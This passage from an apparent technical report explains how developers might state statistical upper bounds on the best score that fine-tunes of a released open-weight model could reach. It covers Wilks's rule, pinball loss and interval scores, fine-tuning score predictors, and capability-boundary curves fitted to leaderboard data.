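The last column assumes that twenty scores had the same average and standard deviation. Doubling the number of runs lowers the joint bound by more than five points and the prediction bound by less than one. The joint bound falls more because it depends on the far tail, where errors in the estimated standard deviation have the largest effect. If the developer knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, the bound for the best of 100 would be 56.5.

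Readers therefore learn very little from a phrase like "95% upper bound". From the same ten scores, a developer could publish 42.9, which seems to leave a safety margin of 17 points below the invented danger threshold of 60 used earlier, or 65.1, which exceeds the threshold.

### Which of the four a release needs

The best attainable score is a maximum, so the joint bound is closest to what a release statement has to cover. In other fields, people often mistakenly use the prediction bound instead. ITRC's *Upper limits used to estimate background threshold values*, American guidance on contaminated land, warns that a 95% upper prediction limit is meant for a single comparison, but that users often apply it to many and so declare clean locations contaminated. In the illustration, if the estimates were exactly right, one new fine-tune would have a 2.7% chance of exceeding the prediction bound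 of 49.6, and the chance that at least one of 100 would exceed it is 94%. For the tolerance bound, the chance for 100 fine-tunes is about 17%, but that bound is not designed for the maximum either, because it allows 5% of fine-tunes to exceed it.

The joint bound's drawback is that someone has to choose K, the number of further attempts it covers. The bound is 57.0 for the best of ten attempts, 65.1 for 100 and about 75 for 1,000. Download counts don't help in choosing K, since most downloaders never train the model. A developer could state the bound for two or three values of K so that readers can see how much it changes.

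A prediction bound is the right choice if the developer instead counts each release's best fine-tuned score as one observation. Suppose it has a record of twenty earlier releases and the best fine-tuned score anyone reached for each within two years. The best score for the next release is then a single new outcome of the same kind, so the prediction bound applies without any choice of K, though such a record takes years to build.

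All four formulas also assume that scores are normally distributed, and fine-tuned scores can be far from normal. Rank and colleagues' three runs of GPT-5.2 on the function-calling test averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, which gives a 95% upper prediction bound of 190% when the maximum score is 100%. NIST describes the prediction formula as fairly robust to non-normal data, except when the sample is small or the prediction is for a single new observation, and a release forecast usually involves one or both. Transforming the scores first helps by keeping the bound within the test's range. The alternative is to use a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

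### Wilks's rule: 59 draws and no bell curve

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to set a tolerance bound using only the ranks of the observations. The largest of n independent draws fails to bound 95% of outcomes only if every draw falls below the 95th percentile. Each draw does so with probability 0.95, so all n do with probability 0.95ⁿ. This chance of failure is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of draws that gives 95% confidence.

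A single freak score then sets the bound, which is awkward in this field, since Zhang and colleagues found outliers in every model family. The developer can use the second-largest score instead. That score fails to bound 95% of outcomes if at most one draw lies above the 95% level, so the condition becomes

$$0.95^n + n \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{\,n-1} \le 0.05,$$

and the smallest n that satisfies it is 93. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives a general rule from which both numbers follow. For the r-th largest of n scores, it amounts to

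$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{i}\, q^{\,i}\, (1-q)^{\,n-i} \le \alpha,$$

where q is the share of outcomes allowed above the bound and α the permitted chance of failure. Moving down the ranking makes the bound less erratic but requires more draws, as *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes. A larger share is expensive too. Using the largest score, a developer needs 149 draws to cover 98% of outcomes and 299 to cover 99%.

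With only ten draws, the largest score bounds 95% of outcomes with 40% confidence. The normal formula reached 95% confidence from the same ten scores, so the rest of that confidence came from assuming a normal distribution. Developers will be tempted to make that assumption anyway because draws cost money. Rank and colleagues' agents used one chip for ten hours per attempt, so 59 attempts would take 590 chip-hours, which many companies could afford. But OpenAI imagined an adversary with a budget of at least $1 million, and 59 attempts at that scale would cost at least $59 million.

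### How reactor analysts use it

Nuclear engineers have relied on this rule for decades. To license a reactor, analysts simulate accidents such as a loss of coolant, with a computer code that has many uncertain inputs. They draw a value for each input at random from a distribution they have specified, run the code, and record an output such as the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing. After 59 runs they take the highest output and compare it with the limit the reactor must respect. If it is lower, they regard the reactor as safe at the "95/95" level. As *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* explains, further runs may still exceed the highest output so far, but only a small share of them should. (Even those runs need not break the limit, which lies higher still.)

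Germany's nuclear safety institute, GRS, brought the method into the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. A regulator can check a number of runs agreed in advance much more easily than a judgement about the shape of a distribution, and the same would be true of fine-tuning.

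Engineers have also found weaknesses in the rule. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on a standard bell curve, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The bound from 59 draws was 2.313. On the illustration's scale, that would be 51.6 instead of 48.2, so not assuming a shape for the distribution would raise a developer's bound by about three points.

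Repeating the analysis also gives a different answer. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) argues that the highest output can vary considerably from one set of runs to the next, so two competent teams may report different bounds for the same plant. It proposes a sign test instead, in which analysts fix the limit first and count how many runs stay below it. This could suit a release decision well, because the threshold stays the same each time someone repeats the test. If experts have already set the danger threshold at a score of 60, and none of 59 randomly drawn fine-tunes reaches it, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such fine-tunes would.

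What developers lack is the random draw. Reactor analysts write down the distribution of every input, so their runs are independent by construction and the population is clear. Nobody has a list of fine-tuning recipes with a probability beside each one. If a developer runs a single recipe 59 times with different random starting points, Wilks's rule covers luck in training and nothing else, and 59 variations on one team's favourite method are not much better. (Dependence between runs needs a treatment of its own.)

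### How unequal costs choose the level

The 95% in these examples is a convention. A developer can instead derive the level from the unequal costs described earlier, using a measure called pinball loss. For a bound u, a later result y and a level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L_\tau(u, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - u) & \text{if } y > u,\\ (1-\tau)\,(u - y) & \text{if } y \le u. \end{cases}$$

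At τ = 0.98, a result 5 points above the bound costs 4.9, and a result 5 points below it costs 0.1. Let F(u) be the probability that the result is at most u. As the bound rises, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$(1-\tau)F(u) - \tau\,(1 - F(u)) = F(u) - \tau,$$

which is zero where F(u) = τ. The best bound is therefore the τ-quantile. With τ set to the cost of forecasting too low divided by the sum of both costs, this is the rule given earlier, and a ratio of 49 to 1 again gives 0.98.

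People will disagree about how heavily to weight a shortfall, but under a bell curve the ratio they choose has a modest effect on the bound. If the mean of 40 and standard deviation of 5 were exact, the bound for one new fine-tune would be 40 at a ratio of 1 to 1, 48.2 at 19 to 1, 50.3 at 49 to 1, and 55.5 at 999 to 1. Raising the ratio about fiftyfold, from 19 to 999, adds only about seven points. It would add more if very high scores were more common than under a bell curve.

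Choosing a level does not determine which quantity to bound. Under these assumptions, the 0.98 quantile is 50.3 for one fine-tune but 57.7 for the best of 100. A developer that argues carefully for 49 to 1 and then applies it to a typical fine-tune has bounded the wrong quantity. The developer also has to allow for estimation error. With only ten scores, the 98% upper prediction bound for a single new fine-tune is 52.6 rather than 50.3.

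### Can a bound be safe only by being useless?

If regulators check only coverage, a developer under pressure will drift towards the useless bound of 100%, because each allowance raises the bound and nobody gets into trouble for one that is too high. Regulators can instead score each bound once the results are in, penalising bounds that are too high as well as bounds that the results exceed.

Pinball loss can do this as well. Multiplied by 50, the loss at the 0.98 level equals the bound minus the result, plus 50 points for every point by which the result exceeds the bound. Suppose three developers each have 50 releases, with later results that average 42, and each developer's score is its average loss, so lower is better. The first always states 100, a useless bound, and has the worst score, 58. The second states bounds that average 60, and one result exceeds its bound by 4 points. Its score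 is 18 plus a penalty of 4 when averaged over the 50 releases, or 22. The third recklessly states bounds that average 45, and ten results exceed theirs by 5 points each. Its score is 3 plus a penalty of 50, or 53, only slightly better than the first developer's.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the theory behind such scores. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Pinball loss is proper for a quantile. For an interval with both a lower and an upper end, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which is the width plus 2/α for every unit by which the outcome misses. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and each unit costs 40. (They attach a minus sign so that higher is better, while most later work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025),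 treats lower as better.)

One of their simulations shows why checking coverage and average width separately is not enough. They generated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that is much harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared three kinds of 95% interval. All three covered very close to 95% of outcomes. The first kind followed the true uncertainty at each moment, with an average width of 4.00 and an average penalty of 9.55. The second used the same interval every time and did worst, with a width of 5.45 and a penalty of 16.09. The third was the narrowest on average, at 3.79, but its penalty was 10.64. It was designed to minimise average width, and the most effective way to do that was to shrink the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

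A developer could do the same with release bounds, perhaps without noticing. It could state generous bounds for models much like its earlier ones and tight bounds for a new architecture, and still have good coverage and a low average. Its misses would be concentrated on the unfamiliar models, where a dangerous surprise is most likely. This pattern would worsen the interval score and pinball loss, because both count the size of each miss.

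Home-made scores can reward bad intervals. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that penalises width and gives a fixed reward for covering the outcome. An absurd method that shrinks the interval to a point in the most uncertain cases gets a better score than the standard interval. They also examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of one weather model with different starting conditions. The five predictions lay too close together, so the researchers looked for the best factor by which to multiply their spread. The best factors under two intuitive but improper scores were 0.05 and 0.02, which amount to claiming near-certainty. Under the interval score for 90% intervals, the best factor was 1.72.

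However, the intervals reached their nominal 90% coverage only at a factor of 2.11. When the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong, the best-scoring interval can cover less than its stated level, so a regulator should ask for coverage as well as the score. Zhang and colleagues report both for their capability boundaries, because an average loss can hide whether the errors lie above or below the curve and at which levels of compute.

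The level has to be fixed before anyone compares developers, since a 90% bound and a 98% bound estimate different quantities. According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), scoring rules can reward honest reporting of a bound defined as a quantile, but no scoring rule does this for the shortest interval with the right coverage, so a regulator can't simply ask for that interval. Scores are also directly comparable only when the forecasts concern the same cases. A developer that releases small variations on one model will score better than one that tries new architectures, even if the second is the better forecaster.

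## How accurately can a fine-tuned score be predicted before the weights are out?

Each score used to compute a statistical bound requires a full fine-tuning run. A developer could forecast some of these scores instead, but the bound would then have to account for the forecast errors. Typical errors in published studies range from about one point to about ten, depending mostly on what information the forecaster has. That can be everything except the result (the model, the training data and the settings), or only measurements from pretraining, in which case the forecaster must also guess what happens in fine-tuning.

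The cases researchers hold back to test their forecasts also matter. If a predictor built from 900 fine-tuning runs does very well on 300 more runs of the same kind, that is good evidence about similar runs, but weak evidence about a training method that none of the 900 used, or about a different model. A release forecast has to hold for untried methods on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

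### When the model and the recipe are both known

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest errors. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times and tried to predict each result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Every run used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The researchers made many training sets from public collections of instructions and answers. These sets had 500 to 25,000 examples, and some were limited to a single field or had up to 20% of their labels corrupted. The researchers also varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples the model processes per step).

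The predictor receives 24 numbers about each run. Fourteen describe the training data, such as the number of examples, the share of near-duplicates and how poorly the model predicts the text. The other ten come from a "probe", a trial of 100 training steps, and include how quickly and steadily the model's error on the training data falls. A set of decision trees turns the 24 numbers into a predicted score.

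On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 1.47 points. Half the predictions were within one point of the true score, and 95.1% were within three. Using only the description of the data raised the error to 3.50 points, and using only the probe raised it to 3.38. Extending the probe's loss curve in a straight line gave an error of 7.43 points.

Luo and colleagues give no interval for a single prediction, but a rough one follows from their results. If scores miss the forecast equally often in both directions, about 2.5% of them land more than three points above it. The forecast plus three points is then an upper bound that holds about 97.5% of the time for one more run of the same kind. That margin is much smaller than the 9.6 points that the prediction bound added in the invented example with ten measured scores.

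The bound covers only that kind of run, though. The researchers split their runs at random, so the 370 test runs used the same model, training method and data sources as the runs used to build the predictor. They also repeated each fine-tune three times and predicted the average, which varies less by chance than a single result.

Their predictions were less accurate on other models. They collected 400 runs on Meta's Llama-3-8B and 450 on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, and trained a new predictor for each. The errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points, respectively. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of runs, which is a plausible explanation. They also say that a substantially different model may need its own fine-tuning runs before the predictions are reliable. They tested each predictor on new runs of the model it was trained on, and did not apply it unchanged to a different model.

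In the Llama result, 73.3% of predictions were within three points, but the error across all predictions was 5.02. Even if each prediction in that 73.3% had missed by as much as the reported tolerances allow, they would account for only a small part of the total squared error, so the remaining 26.7% must have missed by at least 9 points in root-mean-square terms. A margin based on the typical Llama prediction would therefore be far too small for about a quarter of cases.

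### Predicting bad runs is easier than predicting the best one

A release bound depends on unusually good fine-tunes, and these may be harder to recognise in advance than failures. Luo and colleagues point out that a single serious defect in the data often ruins a run. They tested their predictor as a screening tool, completing only the runs with a predicted score above a pass mark. The screening kept 96.0% of the runs that would have passed when the pass mark was 50%, and 84.0% when it was 70%. The 84.0% figure is imprecise because only 2.9% of the test runs, about 11, scored that high.

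In one of their examples, an accurate forecast was far below the best attainable score. The predicted score for the run was 21.2%, and the actual score was 20.2%. The researchers then lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), and removed duplicates and outliers from the data. After these fairly ordinary repairs, the same model scored 48.7%, about 28 points above the forecast.

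A developer could still use such a predictor to search for strong recipes. A 100-step probe took about eight minutes on average, while a full run takes about three GPU-hours in the researchers' example. The developer could therefore probe many more recipes than it could train in full, and then finish the most promising ones. This would probably find a higher score than completing a few recipes chosen by hand, but that score would be only a lower bound on the best attainable one.

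### What more information cannot remove

Three of the same researchers have also worked on how small the error could ever become. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, fix the model, the dataset and the training algorithm, and treat the final score R as random, since the order of the examples and other accidents differ between runs. Let I(c) be everything the forecaster knows after a probe of c steps, and I(∞) everything there is to know from watching the complete run. The smallest mean squared error that any predictor can reach with I(c) is

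$$L(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I(\infty))]}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I(c))] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I(\infty))]}_{\text{part a longer probe can remove}}.$$

A longer probe leaves the floor unchanged but shrinks the other part. Under the paper's assumptions about the later stages of training, that part eventually shrinks no faster than K/c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the training algorithm.

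Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 4 squared points, the removable part is 12 squared points after 100 steps, and α is 0.5. The root-mean-square error is then √(4 + 12), or 4 points. Extending the probe to 400 steps halves the removable part and reduces the error to 3.2 points. At 1,600 steps the error is 2.6 points, and a longer probe can't reduce it below 2 points, the square root of the floor.

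Luo, Wang and Tang tested the idea on models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. For each task and probe length, they ran 1,500 repeats that differed only in random factors. The outcome of fine-tuning was clear almost immediately for SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, but stayed uncertain much longer for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, uncertainty stayed high however long the probe was. Averaged over tasks, the remaining uncertainty relative to the shortest probe was 29.8% after 25 steps, 11.5% after 100 and 9.7% after 200.

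These percentages measure the spread between repeated runs, which the researchers use as a stand-in for prediction error. They don't report the floor in test points, so a developer can't copy a minimum margin from their work. They also adjusted the curves so that uncertainty never rises as the probe gets longer. The theory requires this, but the curves' steady decline is partly a result of the adjustment.

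Both parts of the formula assume a known recipe. A developer about to publish weights faces a further uncertainty, about which recipe other people will use. If r is a recipe drawn from some population of recipes, the variance of the score Y splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid r)] + \mathrm{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid r]),$$

where the first term is the uncertainty that remains once the recipe is known, and the second is the variation between recipes.

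In the TuneAhead paper, Luo and colleagues report each method's R², the share of the variation in scores that its predictions account for. The straight-line method had an R² of 0.81 and an error of 7.43 points, so the standard deviation of the test scores must have been about 7.43/√(1 − 0.81), or 17 points. A forecaster who knew only that somebody would carry out one of these runs could do no better than guess the average, with an error of about 17 points. With the data and the probe, the error was 1.47 points, a reduction of more than 99% in squared error. The description of the data alone reduced squared error by about 96%.

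The ratio would be different for the recipes that outsiders use. The researchers deliberately spoiled some of their datasets, which increased the spread, and used a single training method, which reduced it. But predicting a score to within one or two points depends on having the training data of whoever does the fine-tuning, and on release day the developer has only its own.

### When some scores are known and others are missing

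A forecaster may know nothing about how a model was trained but have its scores on several tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They built a method called BenchPress to predict the missing scores. It builds on 2024 work by Ruan and colleagues, who used a fixed set of standard tests to estimate selected other abilities, but BenchPress can use whatever scores are available.

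The method first converts a percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the converted score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + a_m + d_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is the difference between the model's average and μ, and d_b is the same difference for the benchmark. The last two terms correct for models that do unusually well or badly on certain kinds of test. Using two such terms gave the lowest error on hidden scores, and adding more made the predictions worse.

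Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the data, with a median error of 4.6 points. Some of this error arises because the scores were produced under different conditions, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. The test did not include any entirely new models, because the other half of each model's scores stayed in the data.

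The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to make the same predictions from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points without them. The researchers think the names let it use what it had memorized about the models, possibly including published results. Unless a test on past releases rules out this kind of recall, a language model's forecasts will look more accurate than they would have been at the time.

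In another test, closer to the conditions of a release, the researchers predicted scores for 27 models that came out between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using only data on older models and a few of each new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The last figure understates the error on missing scores, because known scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the other 11, which was 0.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores, the median with ten known was 5.7 points. A forecaster predicting a missing score should expect an error closer to 5.7 points than to 0.5.

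Zeng and Papailiopoulos do give intervals. They first estimate how risky each prediction is, in one of three ways. "Ensemble spread" looks at how much alternative prediction methods disagree. "Matrix support" looks at how much related data exists, such as the number of known scores and the presence of a very similar model. The hybrid uses both. They then compare these estimates with the errors on other hidden scores, and stretch the intervals until they cover the intended share. The full widths, in points, are:

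| Intended coverage | Hybrid | Ensemble spread | Matrix support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.56 | 19.40 | 20.39 |
| 90% | 27.01 | 27.43 | 29.18 |
| 95% | 35.43 | 36.36 | 38.75 |

A median error of 4.6 points goes with a 90% interval that extends 13.5 points on either side of the forecast, partly because half of all errors exceed the median and partly because large misses are common. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same median, an interval 17.5 points wide would be enough for 80% coverage and one 26.7 points wide would be enough for 95%. The hybrid's intervals had to be 19.56 and 35.43 points wide. A bell curve would therefore understate the width by about 2 points at 80% coverage and by almost 9 points at 95%, which is nearer to the level a release bound would use.

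If misses are equally likely in both directions, the top of a 90% interval is an upper bound with 95% coverage. In the invented example, adding 8 points for forecast error to a forecast of 47 gave a bound of 55. Adding the hybrid's 13.5 points instead would give 60.5, just above the example's danger threshold of 60.

In a separate check on 23 benchmarks with plenty of data, the 80% intervals covered between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores, but these scores again came from models already in the data. The researchers did not report coverage for the 27 newly released models, where the intervals would matter most. They found that predictions for new models were worse when based on only the oldest third of the data than when based on only the middle third.

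BenchPress predicts a finished model's scores from other scores it already has, so it can't estimate how much a model will gain from future fine-tuning. A developer that has made its own worst-case fine-tune could use the method to estimate that model's results on tests that are too slow or expensive to run. Even this would be risky for a specialised fine-tune, because the method assumes that scores on different tests are correlated in the usual way. For instance, the mathematics and coding scores of the released gpt-oss would probably have been no help in predicting how the fine-tuned version did on the biology questions that the released one refused to answer.

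### When only pretraining measurements are known

During pretraining, a developer records the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more compute and data. It would be convenient if test scores followed from it. In the favourable case they do, through a simple curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where y is the test score, x measures how badly the model predicts a chosen sample of text, and a, b and c come from fitting the curve to smaller models. Plotting y against e^{cx} then gives a straight line, which the developer can extend to a larger model.

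In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. The sudden rise is the most worrying pattern for a conservative bound, because the smaller models' scores show no sign of it.

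The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering test called CoQA. For the same models and scores, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

The same test can show different trends in different laboratories. Ten of the 46 tests also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models had losses that were too similar.

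The 39% is the share of tests on which a curve fits well, so it doesn't measure forecast accuracy. The researchers held out no data and made no predictions, and a curve that closely fits existing models can still fail on the next one. They describe the result as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 pretraining runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network uses the test scores from the first fifth of a new run, together with the model's loss on individual words instead of only the average, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Over 66 tests, its mean error was 1.99 points. A standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56, even though the researchers gave it the true later loss, which a real forecaster would also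 have to predict.

The network was tested on repeats with new random seeds, a new pretraining dataset, two unfamiliar model families and new tests. For the S-shaped curve, the error on the unfamiliar families was about four times as large as on new random seeds. Among these studies, this is the most direct measurement of how much accuracy a method can lose between new runs and new models. The network lost less, but it did badly on some tests. Its error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, but 5.3 points on BoolQ.

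The network also gives an interval meant to cover 80% of outcomes, and the interval covered 77.6%. That is close, but the figure combines misses above and below the interval, and only misses above it matter for a release bound.

Lourie and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both study models that have not been fine-tuned, so a release forecast built on their methods would also have to predict fine-tuned scores from pretraining scores. For some capabilities, the pretraining scores are too low to help. The base models that Yu and colleagues examined scored near zero on repairing real software faults, and a curve fitted to such scores would predict another score near zero, however well the model could do after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary avoids this problem by relating pretraining compute directly to the scores of models that have already been fine-tuned.

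### The errors side by side

The studies average their errors in different ways, so the figures in the table are not directly comparable. For the same set of predictions, a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean error, and the median is usually the smallest of the three. None of the studies deliberately held out a fine-tuning method to test the forecast on it, although some of the 27 newer models in the BenchPress test must have used methods that the older ones did not.

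| Method | What the researchers held out | Typical error, in points | Interval for a single forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuneAhead on its main model (Luo and colleagues) | New runs with the same model and training method | 1.47 (root mean square), about 1 (median) | No |
| TuneAhead, retrained for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B | New runs on each of those models | 5.02 and 3.75 (root mean square) | No |
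| Risk decomposition (Luo, Wang and Tang) | Nothing; repeats of known recipes show the spread | Not reported in points | No |
| BenchPress (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | Hidden scores of models already in the data | 4.6 (median) | Yes, 27 points wide at 90% |
| BenchPress with five known scores | New models | 4.83 (median, counting known scores as zero error) | Coverage not reported |
| Curve from loss to score (Lourie and colleagues) | Nothing; close fit on 39% of tests | Not measured | No |
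| Neural network on pretraining records (Hu and colleagues) | New pretraining runs, datasets, model families and tests | 1.99 (mean) | Yes, 77.6% coverage for an 80% interval |

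## Can the upper edge of fine-tuned performance be estimated from earlier models?

Zhang and colleagues estimate the upper edge of fine-tuned performance directly, using thousands of models that other people have already fine-tuned. For each of six tests, they estimate a curve relating the computation used to pretrain a base model to how high its fine-tuned scores reach. A developer knows that amount of computation before release, so it could read a value off the curve without running any fine-tunes of its own. This is more direct than forecasting a typical score and adding a margin, because a release bound concerns the best fine-tunes.

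### A curve through the 98th percentile

Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that Hugging Face ran through the same tests until March 2025. The researchers used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated about 2,400 more models, following the leaderboard's procedure.

Each fine-tuned model is a point on a graph. Its height is its score, from 0 to 1, and its horizontal position is z = log₁₀ C, where C is the number of operations used to pretrain its base model. The usual estimate of C is six operations per parameter for every token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, for instance, comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or z ≈ 23.9. Fine-tunes of the same base model share a position and form a vertical stack, and the capability boundary runs near the top of the stacks. Its formula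 is

$$q_{0.98}(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It starts from a floor of y₀, which on a multiple-choice test might be the score from guessing, and climbs by L to a ceiling of y₀ + L. The number β sets how steep the climb is, and a moves the curve sideways, so the boundary is halfway up at z = −a/β. The researchers require β to be at least zero, so extra compute never lowers the boundary, and they don't let the ceiling exceed 1.

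With the invented values y₀ = 0.05, L = 0.80, β = 1.5 and a = −36, the boundary is 20% at 10²³ operations, 45% at 10²⁴, 70% at 10²⁵ and 81% at 10²⁶. Ten times the compute adds 25 percentage points in the middle of the curve but 11 near the top.

The researchers choose the four numbers by minimising pinball loss at the 0.98 level, so that about 2% of models lie above the fitted curve.

They also tried a flat line that ignores compute, a staircase with one level for each range of compute, and a more flexible rising curve. On models from later periods, the flat line's coverage was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, the staircase's by 2.8, the flexible curve's by 2.4 and the sigmoid's by 2.2. By this measure, knowing the compute helps only modestly.

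### Checking the boundary three months later

A curve fitted to older models is useful for a release only if it still holds for later ones. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period and checked it on the next, which gave three comparisons for each test.

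The table shows the boundary at 10²⁴ operations, fitted to all periods together, and the share of later models that exceeded a boundary fitted to the preceding period. The shares pool the three comparisons and come from the study's published data and code.

| Test | What it measures | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Later models above the boundary (intended: 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.828 | 2.6% |
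| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 0.700 | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 0.563 | 0.6% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.539 | 4.8% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 0.535 | 0.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the target for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. The boundary allows only 2% of models to exceed it, so if coverage fell from 98% to 96%, that share would double. Out of 500 later fine-tunes, 20 would exceed the boundary instead of 10.

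In the other direction, the error is at most 2 points, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. Even a useless bound of 100% on every test would count as "within 2 points".

On those four tests, the boundary erred on the cautious side, with fewer than 1% of later models exceeding it. In mathematics it was too low in all three comparisons, with roughly 7%, 3% and 5% of models above it. On IFEval, almost 9% of models exceeded the boundary in the first comparison, in mid-2024, and hardly any did in the third, in early 2025. A developer that checked IFEval only once could therefore have thought the boundary either very safe or too low, depending on the date.

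These rates don't measure how far the models exceeded the boundary, but the appendices show that the largest errors were concentrated in a few ranges of medium to high compute. This is unfortunate because release decisions are hardest for larger models.

Each comparison also extended only one quarter ahead. A published model stays in use for years, so three short comparisons can't show how errors accumulate over that time.

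### Why mathematics moved and knowledge did not

Fine-tuning improves some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that the official base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. This difference probably explains much of the time test's results. If fine-tuning adds little to what a model knows, a better fine-tuning method can't add much either, so the boundary barely moves, but better methods can raise it for abilities that fine-tuning improves a lot.

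The comparison also suggests that compute predicts the upper edge of fine-tuned scores better than the base model's own score does. Base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, but the upper edge rose with compute much more consistently.

A further analysis uses model size instead of compute. For a model with x = log(number of parameters) at time t, the researchers fit

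$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta x + \phi(t) + \delta g(t) + \theta x\,g(t),$$

where q is the 0.98 quantile, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g(t) is 0 before a cutoff date and 1 after it. The effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one. (These letters have nothing to do with the sigmoid's.)

Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. By the late period, small models could score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, while larger models kept a clear advantage in knowledge. The late size effects were 0.76 for MATH Level 5 and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If these use natural logarithms, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model would raise its boundary by about 8 points on MMLU-Pro but only 2 on MATH Level 5, where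 little room is left.

The increase from 0.03 to 0.94 overstates how much any one set of weights improved, though it is still alarming for anyone who has to bound a mathematical skill for several years. Developers trained later models of the same size on far more text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²² operations with 1 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ with 15 trillion. The increase therefore combines better base models with better fine-tuning, and only the fine-tuning can improve weights that are already public.

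The leaderboard data could separate the two, because they include 633 fine-tunes of a single base model, Llama-3-8B, with at least 113 in each of the four periods. The 98th percentile of those scores in each period would show how much a community can improve a fixed base model in nine months, although it would depend on the top three or four models each time. Zhang and colleagues don't report this curve, which would be more useful for a release forecast than either of their analyses over time.

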